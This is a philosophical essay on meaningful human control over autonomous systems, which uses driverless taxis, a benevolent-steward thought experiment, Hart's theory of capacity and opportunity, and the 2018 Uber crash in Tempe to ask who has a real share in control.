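None of the proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track settles every conflict between reasons. Tracking only normative reasons doesn't help, because the reasons for law and for music are both normative. Moral boundaries rule out some options but can leave several acceptable ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of near and distant reasons would settle conflicts if it gave each reason a numerical value, but Kozlovski objects that such numbers would be artificial. He imagines software that advises an officer on how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages.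 Commanders have met mutinies with everything from negotiation to execution, and the officer must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could assign a weight to each consideration and calculate the "best" response, but the precision would be fake. Giving priority to more distant reasons would avoid the numbers, but it wouldn't help the officer choose between justice and reconciliation, which are both distant.

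Kozlovski discusses several ways to proceed. One is to treat the problem as vagueness and arbitrarily pick a more precise meaning, as one might stipulate what counts as "bald". Another comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that when options are "on a par", a person can commit to one and thereby create a new reason to choose it. She thinks people shape who they are by making such commitments. A third is for the system to make no recommendation in these cases, though it would be much less useful if such cases are common.

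These options differ in who gets to choose. Suppose a hospital's software must recommend either patient A or patient B for the only available organ, and the reasons don't settle which. If the designers have arbitrarily fixed how much weight age gets relative to having young children, they have made a choice that others could reasonably have made differently, and the doctor may not know about it. If the software's only explanation is that A is younger, she can't justify the decision to B's family, since other considerations favoured B. Kozlovski also worries that people who see good reasons on both sides will stop contesting the system's recommendations and lose their sense that the decisions are theirs. So when the reasons don't settle a case, the result reflects the designers' preferences unless someone else gets a real chance to choose.

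### A conflict over speed

A single person's values can leave open what a technology should do. In other cases, each person knows exactly what they want, but one group can get it only at another's expense.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi street is 500 metres long. Driving down it takes 90 seconds at 20 km/h and 45 seconds at 40 km/h. The 200 residents want 20 km/h for their children's safety, while the 1,200 people who ride through each day want 40 km/h. The lower speed adds only 45 seconds to each passenger's trip, but that totals 15 hours a day across all passengers.

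One approach is aggregation, which combines everyone's preferences into a single result. In a majority vote, the passengers would win however the residents voted, so the residents' values would have no effect on the speed even though each resident has a vote. If the taxis drove at the average of the speeds people asked for, they would go about 37 km/h. The residents would then have a little influence, but also an incentive to exaggerate, because the average would fall to about 34 km/h if they all asked for 0.

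A simple vote also ignores how much people care. If each resident's preference counted more than six times as much as a passenger's, the residents would win. A child's safety may well matter more than six times as much as 45 seconds, but no measurement can establish the right weight, so whoever chooses the weight effectively chooses the speed.

Another approach is to look for a fair procedure. Baum and colleagues start from John Rawls's point that reasonable people can reason carefully and still disagree. They conclude that the people a system affects should be able to challenge what it does on terms they can engage with. For this, people need readable records, recognised standing to object, and the resources to do so.

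Kuilman and colleagues add that objections can reveal reasons nobody had considered, as with a navigation system that sent drivers through wildfires in California. Such an objection is worth making only if it leads to changes in the system. Designers might change the information the system takes in, its goal or the patterns it picks up from its data.

At a hearing, the residents of the taxi street might say that they worry mainly about the times when children walk to and from school. The taxis could then drive at 20 km/h during those times and at 40 km/h otherwise. If 300 of the passengers travel at school times, the total delay falls from 15 hours a day to less than 4. A vote between two speeds could not have found this solution, because residents would have chosen a speed without giving their reasons.

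Some conflicts have no such solution, as when two patients need the same organ. Kuilman and colleagues accept that designers may sometimes have to admit they can't accommodate everyone's reasons. People can also disagree about which procedure is fair. A coin toss would give the two patients equal chances, but the result wouldn't reflect anyone's values about who should get the organ. And a fair procedure can have a terrible result, for example if the passengers outvote the residents and choose 80 km/h past the school. So even a good procedure needs limits that protect important interests.

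Sometimes each person can make their own choice. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, calls a system's openness to deliberate human intervention "human indeterminacy". He argues that some of it is desirable, partly because it lets users have different priorities from the designers. A news app with a working "less outrage" setting allows this, since Dana can turn outrage down while her brother Omar leaves it up. But Van de Poel also supports limiting human indeterminacy in some cases. He approves of chainsaws that run only when the user presses two switches, which keeps both hands away from the chain, because he thinks the gain in safety is worth the loss of freedom.

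Individual choice works best when the effects fall mainly on the person choosing. Each passenger can set the temperature in their own taxi. If passengers could also set the speed, the residents would bear a risk they had no say in. The speed therefore needs to be decided jointly. A vote can be a reasonable last step once people have explained their reasons and looked for a compromise.

### Values and systems that change

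A good settlement can stop being good because people's values change or because the system does. Van de Poel emphasises that AI systems can adapt to their surroundings without human intervention, so they may stop serving the values their designers built into them. If the taxis learned from passengers' ratings, for instance, they might gradually start to drive faster at school times. Careful design can't prevent all such problems, though it reduces them, because nobody can foresee everything a system will learn. Van de Poel also doubts that giving machines their own moral reasoning would help. He thinks we don't understand human moral abilities well enough to build them, and that the added complexity would probably create more surprises.

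Van de Poel proposes "meta-values", which constrain how a system may change over time. His candidates include reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. For example, a system could store earlier versions of itself, so that people can restore one if the system develops badly. People also need to find out how and why it changed, both to choose the right version and to keep the problem from recurring. Van de Poel wants designers to build in the meta-values as hard constraints that the system can't unlearn. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and is more likely to change. He still wants designers to pursue these values, but in a form that people can revise.

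Meta-values reduce the harm of wrongly settling the conflict between residents and passengers, though they don't settle it themselves. If the school moves, the passengers can ask for the old speed back, and if the taxis begin to speed up, the residents can find out why. But Van de Poel requires only that people be able to reverse changes in the system, not all of its consequences. Restoring last month's software can't undo the injuries of a child whom a taxi has already hit. The meta-values also don't specify who may order a reversal. If only the company can restore earlier versions, it could use that power to undo a concession it made to the residents.

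## Whether reflecting values is a form of control

Even if only a company can change its taxis, it might find out what the residents of a street care about and faithfully adjust the taxis to suit them, without ever asking the residents for anything. The taxis would then reflect the residents' values, but it would be strange to say that the residents control the taxis.

Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022), who defend meaningful human control, report in *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* that critics accuse them of changing the topic from control to something else. They even hold that people can have meaningful human control over a system without being able to intervene in it. The wider conception faces the same charge because its wording closely follows theirs, including the phrase "fair capacity and opportunity".

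### The benevolent steward

Suppose Ingrid inherits a farm from her aunt. Under the will, a steward (who could just as well be a computer program) runs the farm for the rest of Ingrid's life, and she can't instruct, correct or dismiss him. He is devoted to her and understands her very well. When she begins to worry about the decline of birds, he replants the hedges before she says anything. If she had come to care more about income, he would have sown wheat there instead.

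The farm passes the test for reflection, since it fits Ingrid's values and would have been different if her values had been. But Ingrid only lives on the farm and doesn't control it, so reflection isn't enough for control.

Ingrid doesn't control the steward, even indirectly, in Dennett's sense of getting a thing to do what one wants. A change in her values would change what he does, but people can't change their values in order to get a hedge planted. If she asked for potatoes on a whim, the steward would ignore her, because he acts on her values rather than her orders.

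Published accounts of control disagree about cases like this. *Design for values and conceptual engineering* (Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, 2023) describes a proposal by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a person controls an outcome only if it tracks her decisions. She must be able to give an order such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and wouldn't if she didn't, and this must hold in all relevantly similar situations. Ingrid can give no such order, so on this account she has no control. Veluwenkamp and colleagues require a system to respond to a person's reasons, whether or not she has any causal influence over it, and the steward meets that requirement.

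They also need the tracing condition, under which somebody must understand the system and their own responsibility for it. Ingrid may understand the farm well, but if the steward drains a marsh for her and floods a neighbour's field, it would be unfair to blame her, because she could not have prevented it. The tracing condition therefore seems to exclude her. But this relies on a judgement about her responsibility, which the account of control was supposed to help us make. Kuilman (2025) makes a related argument in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*. He says that tracing usually relies on what people caused and knew, and that this isn't enough to establish who is responsible without further moral conditions.

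The capacity and opportunity clauses exclude Ingrid more directly, but only on one reading. The wider conception says that people need a capacity and opportunity "to see their values and interests reflected" in what a technology does. This must mean that people can help to bring the reflection about by understanding, deciding, speaking and acting. If it only meant observing the reflection, Ingrid would qualify, because she can look out of the window and see her values reflected in the hedges.

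This gives a test for control. We keep Ingrid's values the same, rather than changing them as in the test for reflection, and imagine that she does something different, such as complaining, proposing a plan or voting. Under the steward, the farm would run exactly as before, as it would if she lost the ability to speak or write.

Now suppose that Ingrid can overrule the steward but never does, because he is so good. An inspector who studied only the fields and the accounts couldn't tell this farm from the first, but on this one Ingrid has control.

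The power to overrule the steward can improve the harvest only if he makes mistakes, as real stewards do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he makes 200 lasting decisions a year and misjudges Ingrid's values in 2% of them. After ten years, 40 mistakes would still be in place. If she could find and correct each one within a year, there would never be more than about 4 at once. Ingrid may also want to run her own farm for its own sake. Someone who cares only about results might happily do without control and accept the aunt's terms, but that doesn't show that Ingrid has control.

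The steward resembles a master discussed by Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, who lets a slave pursue the slave's own interests. The slave is still unfree because the master could withdraw this permission at any time. If Ingrid's steward could also stop serving her, she is subject to his unchecked power, which political philosophers call domination. If the steward is instead a program that can only serve her values, she isn't at the mercy of its will, but she still has no control over it.

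### Alignment and autonomy

Value alignment means that a system's behaviour fits human values, however this comes about. The steward is perfectly aligned with Ingrid. Abbink and colleagues quote Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that if we use a machine we can't effectively interfere with, we had better be quite sure its purpose is the one we really desire. On this view, alignment matters most where people lack control.

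Alignment, reflection and control come apart in some of the cases described so far:

| Case | Can the people steer or stop it? | Does it fit their values? | Would it change if their values did? | Can they help to bring this about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis that go slowly to save battery power | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ingrid's steward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fire button and a light | Yes | Only by luck | No | No |
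| Taxi speed that follows a fair hearing | No | Largely | Yes | Yes |

The first question is about operational control, the second about alignment and the third about reflection. The wider conception requires a yes to the last two, as well as fairness and protection from manipulation. It doesn't require perfect alignment, since some residents will lose even in a fair hearing.

Personal autonomy is a person's ability to govern her own life by values that are really hers. It concerns her whole life, whereas control concerns a particular technology. Ingrid may choose her work, friends and politics quite autonomously even though she has no say over the farm. The gambling addict who orders his car to take him to the casino has operational control over the car but little control over himself.

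Whether reflection is worth anything also depends on autonomy. Suppose the steward finds it easier to change Ingrid than the farm. He fills the house with books about the beauty of wheat fields, and after a few years she no longer misses the hedges. The farm now fits her values, and if they changed again, the steward would adjust either the farm or the books. A feed could do the same by shaping its readers' tastes and then satisfying them. So when a system seems to reflect what people want, we also need to know how they came to want it.

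### Revising the concept of control

Veluwenkamp and colleagues answer the charge of changing the topic by treating their work as conceptual engineering, which means designing and improving concepts instead of only describing how people already use them. They begin with John Rawls's distinction between a concept and its conceptions, which are more precise accounts of what the concept involves. People who disagree about what justice requires share the concept of justice but have different conceptions of it. A conception can be bad either because it is incoherent or because it is coherent but has harmful moral or political effects.

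They choose between conceptions by asking what the concept is for. Their example is marriage. If its function is to give a special legal and social status to a range of close relationships, a conception that includes same-sex couples performs this function better than one that excludes them. Philosophers can therefore prefer the new conception without claiming that it is what everyone meant by "marriage" all along.

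Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven divide this work into three phases. Philosophers first find out what function a concept has, then ask whether it should have that function, and finally look for the conception that performs the function best. They may keep a current conception, borrow one from another field or create a new one. The conception they choose affects engineering. If control over a weapon requires direct causal influence on each outcome, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow assumes, then nobody can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. If it requires only that outcomes track someone's orders, engineers could try to build an autonomous weapon that meets this requirement.

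Revising a concept too much can change the topic. Someone who defined justice as being hot, for example, would be talking about something else. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven propose that, roughly, two conceptions share a topic if they perform the same function. Veluwenkamp and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a shared function is sometimes a reason to think the topic is the same.

They defend meaningful human control in two steps. They first argue that, for autonomous systems, we should be interested in conceptions of control that are suitably related to responsibility. They then argue that meaningful human control meets this requirement best. The everyday conception would make a person in the driver's seat a candidate for blame she doesn't deserve if she could intervene but didn't know when to. They don't want to replace that conception everywhere, since it works well enough when we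 ask whether someone has control over her own arms.

This method risks making control too easy to obtain. A manufacturer could propose that whoever owns a car controls it, and praise this definition for ensuring that someone is responsible for every crash. Abbink and colleagues explain that a court can't decide someone was in control merely because it would be useful to hold them accountable. The person must have been in control by some independent standard. When lawyers develop that standard for a new area, they can be guided by general legal principles but not by the verdict they want.

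### Which function?

The defence also depends on identifying the right function, and philosophers disagree about which one that is. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because some of the harms machines cause are nobody's fault and we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators for the rest. They think the real problem is whether autonomous machines are built to be acceptably safe. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) keeps the worry about responsibility gaps but argues that the concept is defective and needs to be split in two.

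Whether Ingrid has control in the steward case depends on what control is for. If its purpose is to reduce risk, a steward who never fails is as good as control could be, and it is hard to see what Ingrid lacks. If its purpose is to support fair judgements of responsibility, she lacks control, since we can't fairly blame her for the flood.

The wider conception needs a different function again. The residents' share in control over the taxis matters mainly because it gives them some power over a company that affects their lives, not because it helps us decide whom to blame for a crash. But Veluwenkamp and colleagues assign a similar function to the concept of freedom, which they say indicates a desirable relation to the powerful. By their own method, a critic could say that the wider conception is really a theory of freedom. This seems a better objection than the original one, and pointing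 to responsibility doesn't answer it.

Van de Poel (2025) gives a better answer in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*. He argues that control is a generic concept, which people use for many purposes in many settings. It has no single function to guide a redesign, and changing it would disturb related concepts such as responsibility and democracy. Meaningful human control is a specific concept, with a limited purpose in a limited setting, so philosophers can redesign it without changing the generic concept. Specific concepts can also coexist without contradicting each other, unlike rival conceptions of justice.

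He compares this with brain death. Mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, which left doctors unsure whether such patients were alive. A Harvard committee introduced the concept of brain death to settle how to treat them and when surgeons could take organs for transplant. Van de Poel thinks the new concept succeeded because the committee didn't try to redefine death in general.

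Of the specific concepts he lists, democratic control is closest to the wider conception. Voters can't steer a minister from day to day, but they can have some control over the government. A benevolent dictator who enacted everything the people valued would not give them democratic control, because they would have no influence on the dictator. The wider conception treats taxis and news feeds in the same way. It counts the residents as having control even though they can't brake, but not Ingrid, even though the steward serves her well. Van de Poel also mentions the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who counts control over one's environment among ten basic human capabilities. For her, this includes effective participation in political choices and a real opportunity, not only a formal right, to hold property. The word "control" therefore already covers relations like the one the wider conception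 describes.

The name can still mislead. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven warn that a new term made of familiar words, such as "digital trust", can look like an established concept in a new setting even though its meaning has to be worked out from scratch. "Meaningful human control" is such a term. If the taxi company told residents that they controlled the taxis, many would expect to be able to stop one. The company should tell them what they can influence.

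### Many kinds of control at once

There are different kinds of control, and none is the one true kind. Engineers distinguish open-loop control, in which someone sets a device's inputs, from closed-loop control, in which the results feed back into the inputs, as in a thermostat. Both are control in the full sense, even though neither is democratic.

Even for a single system, people can want control over different things. A designer chooses the training data and the goal, an operator decides whether to act on a particular result, and a government decides where people may use the system. The people it is used to judge may want to know how to behave towards it and how to correct its mistakes. When an algorithm flagged the architect Eyal Weizman as a security threat, the United States revoked his permission to travel there without a visa. The official who dealt with him didn't know why the algorithm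 had flagged him, and wanted fifteen years of his travel history to find out. Giving the official more power to override the result would have helped only if he had understood it, and Weizman would also have needed a way to challenge it.

Control also has several dimensions. A system can be more or less in line with a person's values, and more or less easy for her to understand, monitor, adjust and stop. Her control can also be more or less robust to bad weather, tiredness and other changes in circumstances. Ingrid's farm is completely in line with her values, and if the steward sends her detailed accounts, she can understand and monitor it too. But she can't adjust or stop anything. The case is puzzling because having one's values reflected is a real part of control, and Ingrid has so much of it that it is easy to overlook the parts she lacks.

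In a large system, these parts of control usually belong to different people. Engineers may understand a news feed that only managers can change, while users are the first to notice that it makes them miserable. Many people can therefore each have a little control while nobody has much. Adding up their shares would hide this, so one has to ask whether what the users notice reaches someone who can change the feed, and whether that person has any reason to act on it.

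Control on some of these dimensions can also disappear over time. Kuilman compares a widely used technology to a snowball that picks up more snow as it rolls. Cars, for instance, have accumulated so many rules, institutions and habits that it is hard to imagine living without them. When people can't contest a technology, they may come to accept it as a fact rather than something open to debate. So a society may start out able to reject a technology and gradually lose that ability, without anyone having decided that it should.

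### Too much control

More control isn't always better. In *Too Much Control* (2022), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that the literature on control and technology has overlooked this. He argues that too much control can hinder de-escalation in war and shift blame and guilt onto patients in healthcare. Suppose an app lets a diabetic patient see every blood sugar reading and adjust every dose. If her health gets worse, her doctor may blame her, even if the disease would have progressed anyway.

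The example from healthcare is a problem for the wider conception too. Giving people a say can give institutions an excuse to blame them for the result. The wider conception separates a share in control from responsibility for harm, so it can at least explain why the excuse is bad. It also requires an opportunity, which people may decline to use. The patient could let the app choose her doses and still be able to change them. But if everyone expects her to use that opportunity, it becomes a duty, and she may have been better off without it.

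Control over a technology is often also control over other people. Letting a manager monitor every keystroke gives the manager more control over the office software but reduces the employees' control over their working day. The wider conception requires a fair opportunity for everyone, which is a reason against giving the manager this much control.

Sometimes a machine is safer when people can interfere with it less. Abbink and colleagues say that human control should not be overrated, and point out that self-driving cars would not drive drunk. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes the danger of a car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger on a motorway told it to stop, it might stop in the middle of traffic and cause a major crash.

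These cases count against maximising operational control, which the wider conception doesn't require. A drunk man whose car prevents him from driving has less control over the steering wheel but a better chance of getting home, which he also wants. According to The Living Library, Di Nucci's book on what he calls the "control paradox" similarly observes that people fear new technology will take control away from them, but often introduce it to gain more control over some task. He extends the idea to politics, where citizens delegate power to representatives to be governed better, but may then feel neglected by them.

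A freer machine can therefore be compatible with control if people can influence it at another time or in another way. The drunk man shouldn't be able to overrule the car while he is drunk. When he is sober, he and other road users should be able to question how it detects drunkenness, get its mistakes corrected and help decide when it may take over. If only the manufacturer can change these things, the car may still bring him home safely every night, but his position is much like Ingrid's.

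## Capacity and opportunity to exercise control

Ingrid had no control over her farm because nothing she did could change how the steward ran it. People who have control can do something that makes a difference, such as voting, objecting or braking. They need both the capacity to do it, which lies in themselves, and the opportunity, which lies in their circumstances.

Suppose a driverless taxi's brakes begin to fail, and the control room alerts the engineer who designed them. She has the capacity to prevent a crash because she knows which command would stop the taxi safely. But she has no opportunity to send it, because the taxi is two seconds from a junction and she needs longer than that to read the alert. After the crash, the company publishes the taxi's full technical log and gives the public six weeks to comment. A resident with no technical training opens the log and finds two million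 lines of sensor readings and error codes. The resident has time and information but lacks the capacity to use them.

The engineer needs an earlier warning, because further training would not give her any more time. Another six weeks would not teach the resident to read the log, so he needs an explanation or an expert who works for him.

The boundary between capacity and opportunity isn't always sharp. If the company replaced the log with a clear two-page summary, the resident might notice that the taxi had not responded to three earlier faults. One could then say that he had the capacity all along and lacked only the opportunity to read a clear account. It doesn't matter much whether we say he lacked capacity or opportunity, as long as we ask what he could do with the material and time he had.

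### Two kinds of excuse

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list capacity and opportunity among the conditions for criminal responsibility. The classic discussion of the two is in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's essay collection *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, singles out one sentence as Hart's test of guilt: people we punish should have had the normal physical and mental capacities to obey the law, and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities".

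Under strict liability, a court can convict people who took proper care and had no way of knowing that they were breaking the law. Hart objected to this, and thought the crucial question was whether the person could have obeyed. Many lawyers objected instead that such people lacked a guilty state of mind, such as foresight of the harm, which Hart thought was important but not crucial.

Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces Hart's idea back at least to Aristotle and divides the capacity in two. People must be able to understand the considerations that bear on what they do and to direct their behaviour accordingly.

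Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, develop these ideas by studying excuses. Some excuses, such as insanity, concern the person's capacities, while others concern the situation. If a robber threatens to hurt a man's family unless he drives the getaway car, the man still understands right and wrong, but the threat deprives him of a fair chance to act on that understanding. Brink and Nelkin call the capacities "normative competence" and the freedom from such pressures "situational control". They argue that both matter because it is unfair to blame people who had no fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. Brink later expanded the account into a book, *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* (2021).

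To exercise control, people need the capacity to understand and the capacity to act on what they understand. Designers who want to give people control often think only of the first. Brink and Nelkin mention Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an explosion that drove an iron bar through his skull. Afterwards he found it very hard to act on his own judgements about what he ought to do. Clearer explanations wouldn't have helped him, and they may not help someone who already knows she should stop scrolling through a news feed.

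A reader who finds she can't look away from an angry post would surely stop reading if someone held a gun to her head. But this doesn't show that she can stop in ordinary life, just as the depressed Marcia may be unable to leave her couch on an ordinary day even though she would leave it for a fire. Brink and Nelkin borrow the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between conquering a craving by willpower and circumventing it. An alcoholic can circumvent his craving by pouring away his drink and avoiding the friends he drank with. The "less outrage" setting in a news app, if it works, lets the reader circumvent her urge by turning the setting up in a calm moment.

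How much opportunity a person needs can also depend on their capacity, and vice versa. Brink and Nelkin consider one model in which the two are independent, each with a fixed threshold, and another in which they interact. The interacting model would explain why the same pressure from friends might excuse a teenager but not an adult, who is better able to resist it. It also suits technology better, because five seconds' warning may be plenty for a driver who is watching the road but far too little for one whom the car has allowed to read. So we can't decide how much warning is enough without knowing what state the driver will be in when it comes.

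### From blame to control

This theory of who controls a technology draws on a theory of when to punish people, and Hart himself connected punishment with control. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham explained excuses by arguing that it is wasteful to punish people whom the threat of punishment could not have deterred. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, objects that punishing them might still deter others, such as criminals who hope to get off by faking an excuse. If we would still refuse to punish people with real excuses, excuses must have some value besides making threats efficient.

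Hart finds that value by comparing crimes with wills, contracts and marriages. A will may be invalid if the person who made it was insane, misunderstood what she was signing or acted under a threat. Courts consider her state of mind to check that the will expresses a real choice, even though nobody is accusing her of anything. A valid will gives her some indirect control over what courts and officials will do after her death. Hart thinks excuses in criminal law similarly make people's choices count. He describes the law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out what punishment an action carries and decide whether to act anyway. Without excuses, a person could be imprisoned for stumbling into someone, and her choices would have much less influence on her future.

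Voting on the speed of driverless taxis is more like making a will than committing a crime. The residents are trying to make something happen, and capacity and opportunity help make the result theirs. Still, several things change when these become conditions for control rather than blame.

The getaway driver benefits if the court agrees that he had no fair opportunity to refuse, because he is then less to blame. But a resident who had to work during the only public meeting has lost a chance to influence the speed of the taxis, and being free of blame for that speed doesn't make up for the loss.

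Other people's duties change as well. A court that finds that a defendant lacked capacity can acquit him without having to give him that capacity. Criminal law does require the state to publish a law before punishing people for breaking it, but control requires much more. If the residents can't understand the company's proposal, someone has to explain it, and if they have no time to respond, someone has to wait.

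Opportunity also has to include a link to the technology. People can usually avoid a crime on their own by refraining from it, but a resident can't slow down a taxi by refraining from anything. She might have a free evening, good information and no fear of reprisals, and write a very good letter to the taxi company, but if the company throws letters away, she has had an opportunity to speak without an opportunity to exercise control.

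Brink and Nelkin insist that responsibility depends on having capacities, not on using them well, because otherwise we could never blame the weak-willed. This feature of the legal theory applies unchanged to control. A resident who could easily have attended the hearing but chose to watch football still had her share in control. A company can abuse this point by telling people that they could have objected, so it is important to check whether they really could have.

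Hart's standard is modest in other ways. Responding to a Marxist objection that excuses are worth nothing to someone whom starvation "forces" to steal, he concedes that the freedoms the law offers may be valueless to people too poor to use them, and that the law might have to recognise extreme need as a further excuse. Gardner adds that the requirement mainly protects people from unexpectedly finding that they have broken the law, a danger the law itself creates. People can have this protection in full under repressive laws that they had no part in making. Similarly, a taxi company could treat residents fairly whenever it fined them for blocking the road, without giving them any influence over the taxis.

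Control need not be total. The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that luck affects almost everything people do, which seems to leave them responsible for very little. *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility* argues that he demands too much control, and that being capable of doing the right thing for the right reasons is enough for responsibility. Likewise, a resident can have a real opportunity to influence the taxis even though a storm on the night of the hearing might keep her supporters at home.

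### The tracing condition

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control, the tracing condition is the requirement for capacity. They start with a drunk driver who causes an accident. He may be too drunk at that moment to control the car, but we trace responsibility for the accident back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace it to that person instead.

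Philosophers usually apply tracing to the earlier and later actions of one person. Autonomous systems involve many people, as well as machines that act between them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that, among the people who design, program, operate or deploy a system, there is at least one who meets two conditions:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
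- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and because of the role they occupy.

The same person must meet both conditions. To show why, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends any harm, and the organisation has both the technical knowledge and the sense of responsibility needed to prevent it, but no single person has both.

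The two kinds of understanding can start out in different people. If a programmer explains the weapon's limits to a commander who understands them, the commander meets both conditions. A report that nobody reads is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing ensures somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as identifying someone to blame afterwards.

Understanding an autonomous weapon well enough to control it can be a lot to ask. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would need to consider before using one. She must know its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place. She must also consider how much supervision the mission needs, whether her staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether the enemy could take it over and how well its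 operators are trained. Ordering her to know all this doesn't give her the knowledge. People who rely on computers for decisions may also come to feel less responsible for the consequences. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want better training and licensing, as well as new legal rules on liability.

Even a well-trained operator depends on others. Many aircraft have a system that steers them away from a collision, and pilots normally defer to it in an emergency. Van den Hoven has argued that a pilot ought to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he should. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system later locks him into a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. But he can't inspect everything, so he has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them was careless, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers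 also have a duty to make the pilot's check possible. Otherwise he may have the skill to examine the system but no opportunity to do so.

With some AI systems, nobody may have the skill. Abbink and colleagues note that systems based on deep neural networks can be hard to understand even for their designers. The tracing condition requires someone who can say when the system will fail, but that person doesn't have to be able to explain every step of a calculation. A designer might know from tests that a taxi often overlooks cyclists at dusk, without knowing why, and that could be enough to keep it off the road at that hour.

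The tracing condition also requires less than the wider conception of control, because it needs only one suitable person, who could be an engineer at the taxi company. It could be met even if the residents understood nothing. On the wider conception, everyone who is to have a share in control needs some capacity, though not the same capacity. A resident doesn't need to know how the brakes work, but she does need to know which speeds are possible, what each would mean for her street and how her opinion could affect the choice.

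### Frankfurt cases and the ability to do otherwise

The idea of opportunity is in tension with the theory behind the tracking and tracing conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that, in one standard sense, having control over an action means that one could have done something else. Fischer and Ravizza designed their theory of guidance control not to require this ability, but an opportunity seems to be a chance to do one thing or another.

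Fischer and Ravizza were influenced by a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose Nadia, a mechanic, is deciding whether to report a fault in a taxi. A colleague has secretly put a device in her brain that would make her decide to report it if she started to waver. But she thinks about the passengers and reports the fault without wavering, so the device does nothing. She seems to deserve full credit, even though she couldn't have decided otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on the process that actually led to her decision, which was her own good judgement, and not on whether she had an alternative.

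If this is right, it is unclear why the wider conception should care about opportunity. There are at least three ways to respond.

Brink and Nelkin keep the requirement that a wrongdoer could have done otherwise, but they take it to mean only that she had the general capacities and opportunities to do so and that nothing relevantly impaired them at the time. The device stayed idle and didn't impair anything, so Nadia could have done otherwise in this sense. They admit that she couldn't have done otherwise in another sense, but deny that responsibility requires that kind of ability. This lets them say that Nadia had an opportunity to keep silent, though one may doubt whether she really did, since the device would have stopped her at the first hesitation.

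Another response is that responsibility and control over a technology are different. Frankfurt's example may show that people can be responsible without alternatives, but it doesn't follow that they can have a share in control without alternatives.

The third response explains why responsibility and control might differ. Suppose the residents vote for taxis to drive at 20 km/h, and the company counts the votes honestly and sets that speed. But the company has decided in advance that if the vote goes the other way, it will change the result to 20 km/h. As in Nadia's case, the safeguard is never used, and the actual process is proper. The residents may well be responsible for how they voted. It is much harder to believe that they controlled the speed, since it would have been 20 km/h whatever they did.

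Fischer and Ravizza give a similar example, in which a learner driver steers right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to turn left, the instructor would have steered right anyway. They say she has guidance control but lacks "regulative control", which requires alternatives. The wider conception needs something like regulative control, at least for the residents as a group. The residents need not have been able to want something else, but the taxis must have been able to respond if the residents had acted differently.

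This doesn't commit the wider conception to any power to escape the laws of nature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on theories that don't rely on such a power, and Hart makes the same point about wills. Even if science could fully explain why a woman left her house to her nephew, he gets the house because she chose to give it to him, and he wouldn't have got it if she had chosen someone else. The residents' opportunity depends on whether they have a meeting, a vote and a company that obeys it, which is an ordinary factual question.

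### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it disregarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The operator heard an alert 0.2 seconds before the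 impact, when the car was travelling at about 63 km/h and was about three and a half metres from Herzberg.

No driver could have responded to that alert in time, but the operator was supposed to be watching the road already. The investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She therefore had an opportunity that many drivers in such crashes lack, and it would be wrong to treat her as merely a scapegoat.

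Her capacity is more doubtful. The investigators also pointed to "automation complacency", the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop paying attention. This doesn't excuse looking at a phone, but it means Uber was relying on alertness that people find very hard to sustain. On Brink and Nelkin's interacting model, the few seconds in which she could have acted gave her less of an opportunity than they would have given someone who had been steering all evening.

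Uber chose the one-second delay and kept the car manufacturer's own emergency braking switched off whenever its system was driving. It had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked its recordings to see whether operators were watching the road. It had months to act and the expertise to reverse any of these decisions.

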